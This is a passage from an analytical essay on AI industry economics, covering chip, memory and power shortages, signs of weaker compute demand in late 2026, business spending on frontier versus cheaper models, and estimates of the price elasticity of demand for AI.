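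Memory has been the tightest limit. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer*, all three major suppliers had effectively sold out, and the shortage was likely to last through 2027. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. Epoch AI estimated that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

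Chipmakers also need advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the capacity for TSMC's main packaging method in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. They could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but memory and packaging had few other buyers to outbid, so making more AI chips required more memory and packaging factories.

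Packaging supply has been catching up with demand. The market-research company TrendForce expected TSMC's packaging shortfall to narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, according to Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. Meanwhile, processors have become harder to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* named TSMC's 3-nanometer production as one of the biggest limits, and argued that hyperscalers would spend even more if they could find the chips.

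Finished chips then need electricity. The International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centers will double their electricity use by 2030, according to Scientific American. In the spring, the head of a cloud infrastructure company said that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026, Tech Brew reported. In November, the chief executive of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, said that power, permits and skilled labor limit how fast companies can bring new compute into use, according to Thoelcke.

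Many companies now plan to generate their own power instead of relying only on the grid. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation for individual data centers, enough to power 65% of American homes. But those plans depend on equipment such as gas turbines, and Heim pointed out that turbine makers had seen a decade of flat sales and were not ready for a rush of orders.

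Some of these supply limits come from earlier doubts about demand. A chip factory loses money if too much of it stands idle, so TSMC won't build one just because a developer hopes to need a hundred times more chips. If memory and turbine makers had been sure of demand several years ago, they could have built more capacity by 2026.

Developers can also get more from the chips they have. Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. Further gains like this could relieve a shortage before new factories open.

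### Signs of weaker demand in autumn 2026

On November 11, 2026, a day after CoreWeave reported its results, Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower said that data center spending through 2030 might total $3 trillion or $4 trillion, not the $7 trillion her firm had projected.

These statements are compatible because they cover different periods. CoreWeave had found customers for 2027, while Link was forecasting several years beyond that. If her lower forecast covers four years, it averages $750 billion to $1 trillion a year, roughly what companies were already spending on AI in 2026. So spending could stop growing, or even fall a little, while every chip was still rented. Supply limits could also lower spending forecasts, since companies would spend less on data centers if they couldn't get electricity for them.

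More direct signs of weakness appeared later in November. According to a SemiAnalysis report to clients, SpaceX cut its rents for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. 自由時報 noted that neither company had confirmed the news. Anthropic's reason was unclear.

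The 50,000 chips were only about 0.3% of the AI compute working at the end of 2025, but other owners had similar trouble. In The Information, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that startups had committed to more servers than they needed.

New supply could explain much of this. SpaceX has reason to find tenants before a large supply of new Nvidia chips arrives in 2027. A new US rule also blocks Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, so suppliers will probably send some of those chips to the United States instead, as Parekh explains.

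Paid use of large models, measured in tokens, rose 79% from October to November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). But prices fell so much that spending rose only 8%, after growing 40% in October. According to Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, found that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most. At 8% a month, spending would still grow 2.5-fold in a year, and one month is too short to establish a trend.

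### How a shortage can exaggerate demand

Suppose a developer needs 10,000 chips but expects each supplier to deliver only half of any order. The developer orders 10,000 from each of two suppliers, who together see demand for 20,000. Once both can deliver in full, the developer cancels one order. Total orders fall by half, although the developer needs as many chips as before.

Double ordering of this kind is hard to measure, but the conditions for it existed in 2026. CoreWeave's chief executive reportedly said that demand for its 2027 capacity was ten times what it could supply. If every customer had asked five similar companies for the same chips, real demand would have been only twice their combined supply.

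Fear of future shortages can also make companies buy early. In April, some paid more than the current rate to secure chips for later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). SemiAnalysis found that chip-rental companies were buying hardware before prices rose further, which tightened supply and pushed prices up. SpaceX may be the largest example. *Anthropic要跑？*, a report from the Chinese news outlet 钛媒体, argued that SpaceX was buying far more than it needed. It cited an estimate by the bank Nomura that SpaceX became Nvidia's biggest customer in the second half of 2026 and would take 20% to 40% of Nvidia's NVL72 server racks in 2027.

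Binding contracts limit double ordering. Some AI developers were paying more than 20% of a contract's value in advance, and few would do that twice for the same chips. But a company that has misjudged its needs can't cancel such a contract, so it tries to sublet the chips. Weak demand may therefore appear first as companies offering servers for rent, while the official backlog stays the same.

Power plans may be exaggerated as well. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI. If each gigawatt of planned on-site gas power served a gigawatt of data center, those data centers would cost about $6.7 trillion, close to Link's original forecast for all data centers through 2030. Even allowing for spare generators, companies are unlikely to build everything they have planned.

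Subsidized prices also add to demand, because people use more AI when investors pay part of the cost, as they do for ChatGPT's free users and for subscribers whose heavy use costs more than their fee. Phillips's claim that the whole industry charges too little to cover its costs is too broad. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, and that would have risen to only about 30 cents if its prices had since halved with no change in its costs. Demand from its business customers would also probably fall less than demand from free users if subsidies ended.

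Deals among linked companies can make one user's demand look like demand from several. A hyperscaler may rent chips from a company like CoreWeave and then rent them to an AI developer. The same chips appear in CoreWeave's backlog, the hyperscaler's backlog and the developer's commitments, so adding the three would count them three times. Nvidia also helps fund purchases of its own chips, because it owns part of CoreWeave, one of its customers.

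Anthropic cannot cancel some of its SpaceX contracts until January or March 2027, after which either company can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left and SpaceX quickly found new customers at similar prices, that would show that chips were still scarce. If the chips stood idle even after further price cuts, that would show that demand had become the limit, at least for chips of that age.

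## Do customers keep paying for more capable models?

During 2026 many businesses moved routine work to cheaper AI models, and the most expensive model accounted for only a small share of use. Yet most spending still went to models at or near the frontier. Whether the shift to cheaper models amounts to performance overshoot depends on why customers chose them.

If AI models had become good enough for most uses, buyers would choose older or cheaper models even when better ones were available, and the premium for the best models would shrink. AI models were still improving quickly in 2026, so slower technical progress would not be a good explanation for such a shift, though it could explain much of what PC owners did.

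A company may want the best model but be unable to afford it for every task. Or it may find that this year's cheap model beats last year's expensive one, so it gets more capability for less money. The clearest case of overshoot would be a company that ignored a better model even when it cost only slightly more.

### The slow start of Fable 5

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the most capable model that businesses could buy. It cost $50 per million tokens of output, twice as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Ramp, a payments company, tracks spending by more than 70,000 American businesses. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic over a month, and 11.4% of what they paid for them. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about half as much as Fable 5 and accounted for 25% of the tokens bought from OpenAI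 and 23% of the spending on them.

In another Ramp breakdown for July, Fable 5 accounted for only 8.0% of spending on Anthropic models and Opus 4.8 for 28.0%, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The ten models listed account for only 63% of the total, which probably includes spending that Ramp could not assign to a model. Of the spending on those ten models, about 13% went to Fable 5 and 44% to Opus 4.8.

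One month of data can't support Ramp's conclusion that Fable 5 showed the limit of what businesses will pay for AI. Fable 5 had only returned on July 1 after a three-week suspension under export controls, and on July 24 Anthropic released Opus 5, which nearly matched it at half the price. Still, Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic had stalled at 11% by late August.

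Opus 4.8 was also expensive. Its output price of $25 per million tokens was about twice that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and four times that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). The July figures therefore show that few businesses would pay double for a modest improvement, but businesses may still have wanted more capability.

The evidence from August is stronger. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in early August to 45% by September, still above its level at the start of July. Some companies had made a cheaper model the default for all their staff because they found it nearly as good. This is close to a standard case of overshoot, at least for those employees' work.

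Median spending also fell in August among the 1% of businesses that spend the most per employee, which provide about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. It fell by 9.7% to $7,205 per employee per month, but many engineers take holidays in August, and Ramp's figures for this small group are volatile. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the median had reached $10,200 by October, so the heaviest users had not reached a limit in the summer.

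### Cheap models gain tokens faster than money

Vercel runs a gateway that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Changing models takes one line of code, so customers can easily leave a model that costs too much. Open-weight models handled 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026. Their share was 29% in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), and 56% by August, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

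Their share of the money grew too, but remained much smaller. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) put it at 8.6% in July, more than double the June share. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, found a similar gap among businesses more generally in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). The last column of the table follows from the two shares:

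| Data | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of other models' tokens, relative to open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June | 29% | Under 4% | About 10 times or more |
| Vercel, July | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times |
| Vercel, August, from Vaughan-Nichols | 56% | 14% | 8 times |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | 19% | 4% | 6 times |

In July, at least, open-weight models did not take revenue away from other models. Total spending on the gateway rose 37%, so spending on other models still grew by about 30%. Much of the use of cheap models may have been for work that nobody would have given to an expensive one.

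Almost all the growth in open-weight spending came from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which can carry out long agent tasks and cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. So even customers looking for lower prices paid more for models that could do harder work.

Later figures from another gateway show open-weight models spreading among large companies. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that these models' share of tokens on Databricks, a data-processing platform, rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. The comparison covers only models that Databricks hosts itself, so it is weak evidence about customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

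By contrast, only 6.4% of Ramp's customers that paid for AI in August used platforms that offer open-weight models. Both findings can be true if a few heavy users send most of the cheap tokens. Vercel's customers mostly build software products, and they may process millions of similar requests and notice small differences in price.

By mid-November, the models used by the most teams on Vercel were mainly cheaper ones. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) show that 19.0% of teams used Jev, a model designed to use few tokens, 15.8% used Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 9.6% used the more expensive Claude Opus 5.5. A team that sends a few requests counts the same as one that spends millions of dollars, so these percentages don't show which model earns the most.

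### Is the premium shrinking?

OpenAI cut prices after business customers became more cautious and moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese models, The Next Web reported. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, but did not change the price of Sol, according to State of AI's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Racing to Become the Same Company* (2026). It evidently expected customers with harder tasks to keep paying Sol's full price.

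Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models can force such price cuts without winning many customers. If a business can switch to a free model that does the job nearly as well, OpenAI has to price Luna with that alternative in mind even if the business never switches.

Anthropic looked better protected. In July it received 65% of the spending on Vercel's gateway while handling 30% of the tokens. Its average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other developers combined, up from 3.4 times in June. It also received more than 80% of the spending on coding. Because customers can easily switch models on the gateway, this is good evidence that many found Claude worth the higher price.

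The increase from 3.4 to 4.4 is less impressive because the average price of other developers' tokens fell when customers sent them more routine work. GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's cheapest model on the gateway, accounted for 85% of the tokens OpenAI added in July. If customers had kept June's mix of models, the average price across the gateway would have barely changed instead of falling 13.6%. Anthropic's premium can therefore rise without anyone paying more for Claude. Vercel also values every token at its list price, which hides discounts.

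Prices fell faster after July. The average price on the gateway dropped another 23.2% in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). An index of what customers paid for Anthropic's tokens fell from over $1.70 per million in mid-September to $0.83 in October, according to the Chinese news report *AI交易裂缝扩大* (许). OpenAI's equivalent was $0.45, so Anthropic's customers were then paying a little under twice as much per token as those of its main rival. The average price paid can halve without any cut in list prices if customers move to cheaper models or reuse more stored text, which developers bill at a lower rate.

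The price of a token is an incomplete guide anyway, because customers want finished work. An agent may read the same files many times, fail and start again. As PitchBook argues, the number of steps and the failure rate matter more to the cost of a task than the price of a token. If someone repeats a task until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost is:

*cost of a finished task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success*

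Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one costs $5 and succeeds 90% of the time. Checking each result takes $20 of an engineer's time. The cheap model then costs $42 per finished task, and the expensive one about $28. If software can check the results for free, the cheap model costs $2 per finished task and the expensive one $5.56.

The premium can disappear quickly. In the same example, once the cheap model succeeds 76% of the time, it becomes the better buy even with the $20 checks, although it still fails more than twice as often as its rival. Tunguz, an investor, calculated that in mid-August the six models with 80% of the volume on OpenRouter, another gateway, scored 77% as high as the best model on a general test and cost a fortieth as much as Fable 5. That 23% gap can be trivial for summarizing an email but decisive for rewriting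 a large program.

### Jumps in revenue, or one long curve?

Epoch AI's You and Bye suggest that AI revenue jumps when models cross a threshold of usefulness. GPT-3 was a niche product, and OpenAI earned only $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised its annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023, but growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents brought another jump starting in late 2025.

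On this account, each jump follows an S-curve. Revenue rises quickly while customers discover what the new models can do, then levels off until the next threshold is reached. Total revenue can keep growing as long as new curves begin before old ones flatten.

Alternatively, frontier AI as a whole may follow a single growth curve, which flattens as developers use up the easy improvements and most potential customers adopt the product. Growth would then slow from threefold a year to 20% or 30%, as it has at older technology companies, and the coding boom could be the industry's last period of very fast growth.

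A warning from December 2025 shows how hard it is to tell the two apart in advance. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) found that the share of businesses paying for AI stayed at 45% in November. The effect of earlier advances had faded, and Ramp thought another rapid rise would require a major advance. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4.5. Agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled in the following week, according to Menlo Ventures, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled by August 2026.

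The share of businesses paying for AI rose only to 56.8% by October 2026. The number of customers grew by about a quarter while revenue tripled, so most of the growth came from customers who found much more to do with AI. That fits the threshold account better than gradual adoption.

Revenue growth was already slowing in 2026, though. According to You and Bye's rough figures, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again. Under both accounts, growth slows after the coding boom. They differ on what happens once models can manage large projects or do most office work outside programming.

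Each new threshold also has to add more revenue than the last to sustain the same growth rate. The two companies added about $75 billion of annualized revenue between January and August. Adding another $75 billion would raise their revenue by only 71%, and tripling it again would require adding $210 billion.

Customer support may be the next large use. Its share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, while engineering accounted for 72%. Kharazian expects support teams to rely on fast, cheap models. If so, AI could spread to a new occupation without creating much demand for better models. Kharazian (2026) suggests in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that image and video models, which are expensive to use, could push spending the other way. So far, businesses use them mainly for marketing.

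### Why AI may differ from PCs

A more capable AI model may do tasks that the previous one could not, whereas a faster PC did the same tasks sooner. But for many tasks, improving quality beyond a certain point adds little value. If a model already reads 99.5% of a company's invoices correctly and each mistake costs $10 to fix, a perfect model would save only five cents per invoice. The company has no reason to pay more than that for the improvement, even if the new model is also much better at mathematics.

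Harder tasks can also use far more computation, since an agent can test ten solutions to a problem instead of one. Agents produced 64% of the output tokens that OpenAI's models generated for business customers in June 2026, according to the company's *Enterprise signals*. On Vercel's gateway, Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as an earlier Kimi model.

People's time still limits how much work they give to agents. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of weekly use. Kharazian (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share on Ramp fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card payments. This doesn't rule out agents that work through a weeknight, but employees evidently still start and supervise most tasks.

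Some of the extra computation is worth little to the buyer. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reported that Amazon closed an internal ranking of employees' token use after some employees ran throwaway tasks to raise their rank. Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code in four months and then limited employees' use. One Uber executive saw no clear link between token use and better features for customers.

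The strongest reason to expect AI spending to keep growing is that AI can do work that companies now pay people to do. The median business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, or about $196 a year. If AI made an employee with a $60,000 salary 1% more productive, it would be worth $600 a year, about three times that amount. The top 1% of businesses have less room to increase their spending. They spend $10,200 per employee a month, or more than $120,000 a year, which is as much as many professionals earn. To spend several times that, they would have to replace staff or earn far more from each employee.

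The link to wages is also weaker in practice than the argument implies. Menlo Ventures found that 55% of the increase in AI spending came from new budgets, so at most 45% came from existing software and labor budgets combined. Companies are not yet funding AI mainly from savings on wages, though they may be using it to avoid future hiring, which wouldn't show up in these figures.

Even if AI does $1,000 worth of work, its developer can't charge $1,000 when a competitor will do the same work for $20. The difference goes to the customer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gives American consumers $172 billion a year of value beyond what they pay. Developers don't receive that value as revenue, so they can't spend it on chips.

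How long a developer can charge a premium depends on how quickly competitors catch up. Ramp puts open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier, and Stanford HAI found that the gap between the top models had been shrinking. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology did (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A customer who waits six months may get today's best performance for a small fraction of its current price.

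### Which demand pays for large training runs

When customers use existing models more, running those models takes more chips, but the company that runs a model doesn't have to be the one that trained it. A cloud company can download an open-weight model, run it and keep most of the revenue. Such demand can fill data centers around the world without giving any developer the money for a larger training run.

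A developer profits from demand for better models only while it stays ahead of its rivals. Suppose a company spends $10 billion to develop a model, which then earns $1 billion a month more than it costs to run. If rivals need a year to catch up, the model earns $12 billion, more than it cost to develop. If they need six months and then force prices down to cost, it earns only $6 billion. The company would have to spend less on its next model, even if customers were using AI more than ever.

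Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent $1.70 on using AI for every dollar that went into developing models in 2026. Frontier labs received 69% of that spending, or about $1.17 for each development dollar if they did nearly all the development. After development, that leaves 17 cents to cover serving those customers and all other costs. Consumer subscriptions add revenue, but the margin is thin, and a large shift toward other suppliers' models would make it harder for the labs to cover their costs.

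A developer can fund its next training run with revenue from any of its models, not just the most expensive one. Anthropic, for example, earned more from Opus 4.8 than from Fable 5. A developer can also use a very large model to train cheaper ones or to help its own researchers, so low sales of Fable 5 don't prove that it was a poor investment. Continued training depends on whether customers keep buying from companies that train frontier models, at prices well above the cost of running those models.

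By that standard, the shift toward cheap tokens looks less dramatic. According to 许, Goldman Sachs found that total token use had grown about 18-fold since December 2025 and that demand for frontier models had grown half as fast. Even if "half as fast" refers to the compound rate, demand for frontier models grew more than fourfold in less than a year. Lower prices have offset much of that growth, so spending is a better guide than token use to what developers can afford.

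Among Ramp's customers, frontier models' share of AI spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5% in October, while total AI spending rose 1.65%. These figures imply that spending on frontier models grew about 4.4% that month, a pace of roughly 1.7-fold a year. The cost of the largest training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year. Ramp's sample may have missed much of the growth, since spending rose 40% in October on a separate index of paid model use. But if business spending everywhere grew only as fast as it did among Ramp's customers for several years, developers could not fund 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs from business sales alone.

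## When computation gets cheaper, do buyers spend more on it?

A company whose AI bill falls by half can keep the savings or use more AI. Whether total spending rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, lower prices increase developers' revenue, which they can spend on chips. If it is below 1, developers need new customers or new uses to keep their revenue steady.

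### What a price cut does to spending

The simplest model assumes that the elasticity is the same at every price:

*Q = A · P^(−e)*

*Q* is the quantity bought, *P* the price and *e* the elasticity. *A* stands for everything else that affects demand, such as the number of customers and how useful the product is to them. Spending is price times quantity:

*spending = P · Q = A · P^(1−e)*

Suppose the price falls tenfold and *A* stays the same:

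| Elasticity | Quantity bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | Falls to about a third |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | Roughly triples |

In November 2026, paid use of large models rose 79% while spending rose 8%, so the average price per token must have fallen about 40%. If nothing else had changed, the elasticity would be about 1.15. But *A* probably grew that month too, and the average price fell partly because customers switched to cheaper models.

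### Jevons's argument about coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's use of coal, because they made power and iron cheaper and people found more uses for both. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863, so their iron output must have grown more than 30-fold. Railways were spreading in the same years, so cheaper production can't explain the whole increase.

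Better algorithms could affect chips in the same way. Suppose developers find a way to get the same results with *k* times less computation, and prices fall by the same factor. Customers then want *k^e* times as many results, and each takes 1/*k* as much computation:

*change in chip use = k^e ÷ k = k^(e−1)*

If *k* is 6, chip use falls by about 30% at an elasticity of 0.8 and rises by about 43% at an elasticity of 1.2. Cheaper chips always lead customers to use more computation, even if they spend less on it, whereas more efficient algorithms can reduce the amount of computation they use.

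The formula assumes that developers pass on the whole saving. If they only halved their prices, use would rise 2.3-fold at an elasticity of 1.2, but chip use would fall by 62%. Developers would keep the rest of the saving as profit and might spend some of it on chips for research.

During a shortage, the number of chips in use can't change much, so rents adjust instead. If the number of chips is fixed and chip rent is the only cost, a *k*-fold gain multiplies rents by *k^((e−1)/e)*, where *e* is the elasticity of demand. The same sixfold gain would raise rents by about 35% at an elasticity of 1.2 and lower them by about 36% at 0.8.

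### How fast prices are falling

The estimates that show prices falling fastest track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Few customers saved that much, because most moved to better models. The average price customers paid on the OpenRouter gateway stayed fairly steady through 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens.

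A price index based on the models people use falls more slowly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, built one from OpenRouter data for February 2024 to October 2026. They found that prices, adjusted for capability, speed and other features, fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. Nearly all of the decline came from new models. Developers rarely changed a model's price after release, and when the price of a heavily used model did change, it was as likely to rise as to fall.

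In July 2026, OpenAI made unusual price cuts, including an 80% cut that lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's output price from about $6 to about $1.20 per million tokens. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.50. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI credited its GPT-5.6 Sol model with making the July cuts possible by finding computations that the company could do in advance, run in parallel or skip. But Willison also reported that Google had scheduled the prices of two of its Gemini 4 models to double on December 1.

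Cheaper hardware explains only part of the decline. Chip performance per dollar improves by 1.49× a year, so a 3.4-fold fall in prices leaves a factor of about 2.3 to be explained by better algorithms, more efficient use of chips and thinner profit margins.

Direct estimates of efficiency gains are in the same range. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8× a year. At that pace, a sixfold gain takes about 21 months. For running models, Epoch AI's figures on the world's capacity for AI agents imply an efficiency gain of about 1.8× in a year, separate from the growth in raw computing power.

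### Evidence from earlier computers and chips

Buyers of the first integrated circuits responded strongly to falling prices. Between 1962 and 1968, the average price fell from $50 to $2.33, and Tilton's figures imply that American production rose from 80,000 circuits to about 134 million. If price had been the only cause, the price elasticity of demand would have been 2.4. The true elasticity was lower, because the Apollo program and other new uses would have increased demand at any price.

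*Some Estimates of the Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* (Brynjolfsson, 1994) estimates that in 1987 American buyers got $50 billion to $70 billion of value from information technology beyond what they paid for it. This extra value was about three times what they spent on the equipment. If demand follows the formula above, the extra value equals spending divided by *e* − 1, so a ratio of three implies an elasticity of about 1.33.

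That calculation includes buyers who would have paid enormous prices for a computer, and the formula is least reliable at those prices. If it includes only prices up to 20 times the 1987 level, an elasticity of 1 gives the same ratio. So the result suggests an elasticity between 1 and 1.33, but it depends heavily on the shape of the demand curve.

By the turn of the century, falling prices no longer raised spending on chips by much. Between 1996 and 2016, the price of a given amount of computing fell enormously, but the chip market grew only 5% a year, slightly faster than the world economy, which grew about 4.5% a year in dollars. Buyers were spending about the same share of their income on chips and getting far more computing for it, as happens when the price elasticity of demand is close to 1.

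Demand may become less sensitive to price as a product matures. The first price cuts on integrated circuits made them affordable for whole industries that had never used them, while later cuts mostly let existing buyers get more of them. If AI follows the same path, price cuts will raise spending by less in the 2030s than they do now.

### Studies of language models

Researchers have measured the price elasticity of demand for AI mostly with data from OpenRouter, and their results range from almost 0 to almost 2. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found the lowest elasticity, below 0.1. Models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. But the study compared different models without fully accounting for their quality. Better models usually cost more, and people use them for their quality, which hides much of the effect of price.

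Zhang and colleagues found an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model after accounting for measured capability, speed and developer. This estimate is probably still too low, because benchmarks miss some of what customers value. If the elasticity were 0.7, a developer that raised its price by 10% would lose only about 6.5% of its sales, so its revenue would rise and its costs would fall. It could keep raising prices and earning more, but developers evidently don't believe they can do this. The researchers calculated from developers' profit margins that current prices would make sense if the elasticity were between 1.4 and 1.9.

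When developers changed the list price of a closed model, customers responded slowly, making half of their eventual adjustment in about five and a half weeks. Allowing for that delay, the estimated elasticity was 0.87, with a 95% range of 0.36 to 1.49.

Demirer and colleagues held quality constant in a better way, by comparing the many companies that sell access to the same open-weight model at widely varying prices. They measured how each company's daily sales of a model changed as its price for that model moved relative to the others'. This gave an elasticity of 1.11, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Without adjusting for which model customers were buying, the same data gave only 0.55, which shows how much differences in quality can distort the estimate.

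Some of the measured response to price may have come from software. OpenRouter can automatically choose which company handles each request, partly based on price, so a company that cuts its price can gain traffic without any customer noticing.

The largest price changes came in the summer of 2026. From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter sold OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna at half price. OpenAI cut its own list prices on July 30, which brought the total discounts to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. At those discounts, spending would have slightly more than doubled on Terra and risen by about 38% on Luna. The implied price elasticities are about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

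These figures exaggerate the effect of price, because both models were less than three weeks old when the sale began and would have gained users anyway. In the six days after the sale ended and prices doubled, average daily use was 38% higher than during the sale. Demand was presumably growing for other reasons, which must also have added to the gains during the sale.

### Why one model can mislead about the whole market

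A customer who switches to a cheaper model adds to that model's sales but may add nothing to the market's total. Suppose ten equally popular models each sell 100 units. One halves its price and sells 100 more, with 80 coming from rivals and 20 from new use. Its revenue is unchanged, so its elasticity is 1. If all ten halve their prices, they can't take customers from one another, and total sales rise from 1,000 to about 1,200. The market's revenue falls by about 40%, which implies a market elasticity of about 0.26.

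The same problem arose with personal computers. *Estimating Demand Elasticities in a Differentiated Product Industry* (1997) modeled the differences among PCs as distances on a scale of quality to estimate each product's elasticity. A PC with many close substitutes can lose most of its buyers when its price rises, even if almost all of them buy another computer instead.

Switching was common during OpenRouter's sale too. Terra and Luna's share of its tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three-quarters of that gain came from other developers' share. Use of those developers' models still rose slightly in absolute terms, so some of the extra use of Terra and Luna may have been new. But customers who normally buy directly from OpenAI also had a reason to use OpenRouter while it was cheaper. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that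 OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, so a small shift in usage from elsewhere could look like a surge there.

Demirer and colleagues conclude from their elasticity of 1.11 that cheaper AI probably doesn't raise total spending in the short run. If the elasticity is barely above 1 when customers can switch to an identical product, it should be well below 1 for the market as a whole.

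Over several years, however, the response could be much larger. A company needs time to notice a lower price, test the model and build a product around it, so a study of daily prices captures very little of this response. Some uses only make sense below a certain price. Generating a million tokens with a coding agent would have cost $60 with GPT-4 in 2023, but costs $0.50 with GPT-6 Luna. Borri and colleagues found that agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by April 2026, an increase nobody could have predicted from how customers reacted to a 10% discount in 2024.

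Studies of single models overstate the market's elasticity because they count customers who switch from other models, while short studies understate it because they miss new uses that develop later. No study has yet measured the elasticity of the whole market over several years.

Sales data can't settle the question either. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, OpenAI's revenue grew about threefold a year while quality-adjusted prices fell 71% a year. Very different elasticities fit those two numbers:

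| Elasticity | Effect of lower prices on yearly spending | Growth in *A* needed for revenue to triple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −46% | 5.6-fold |
| 1 | None | 3-fold |
| 1.5 | +86% | 1.6-fold |

If *A* stopped growing because most potential customers already used AI for everything they wanted, spending would nearly halve in a year in the first case and almost double in the last. As long as *A* grows quickly, revenue rises in all three cases, so several years of strong sales are weak evidence of which case is right.

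The price index also treats a better model as if it were a cheaper one, which isn't always reasonable. For example, GPT-3 couldn't have written a large program at any price. Some of the growth that appears to come from lower prices comes from models doing new things, and that growth would slow if capabilities stopped improving, even if prices kept falling.

### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

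On January 20, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that nearly matched OpenAI's best at a small fraction of the price. DeepSeek had estimated that the computing for the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value.

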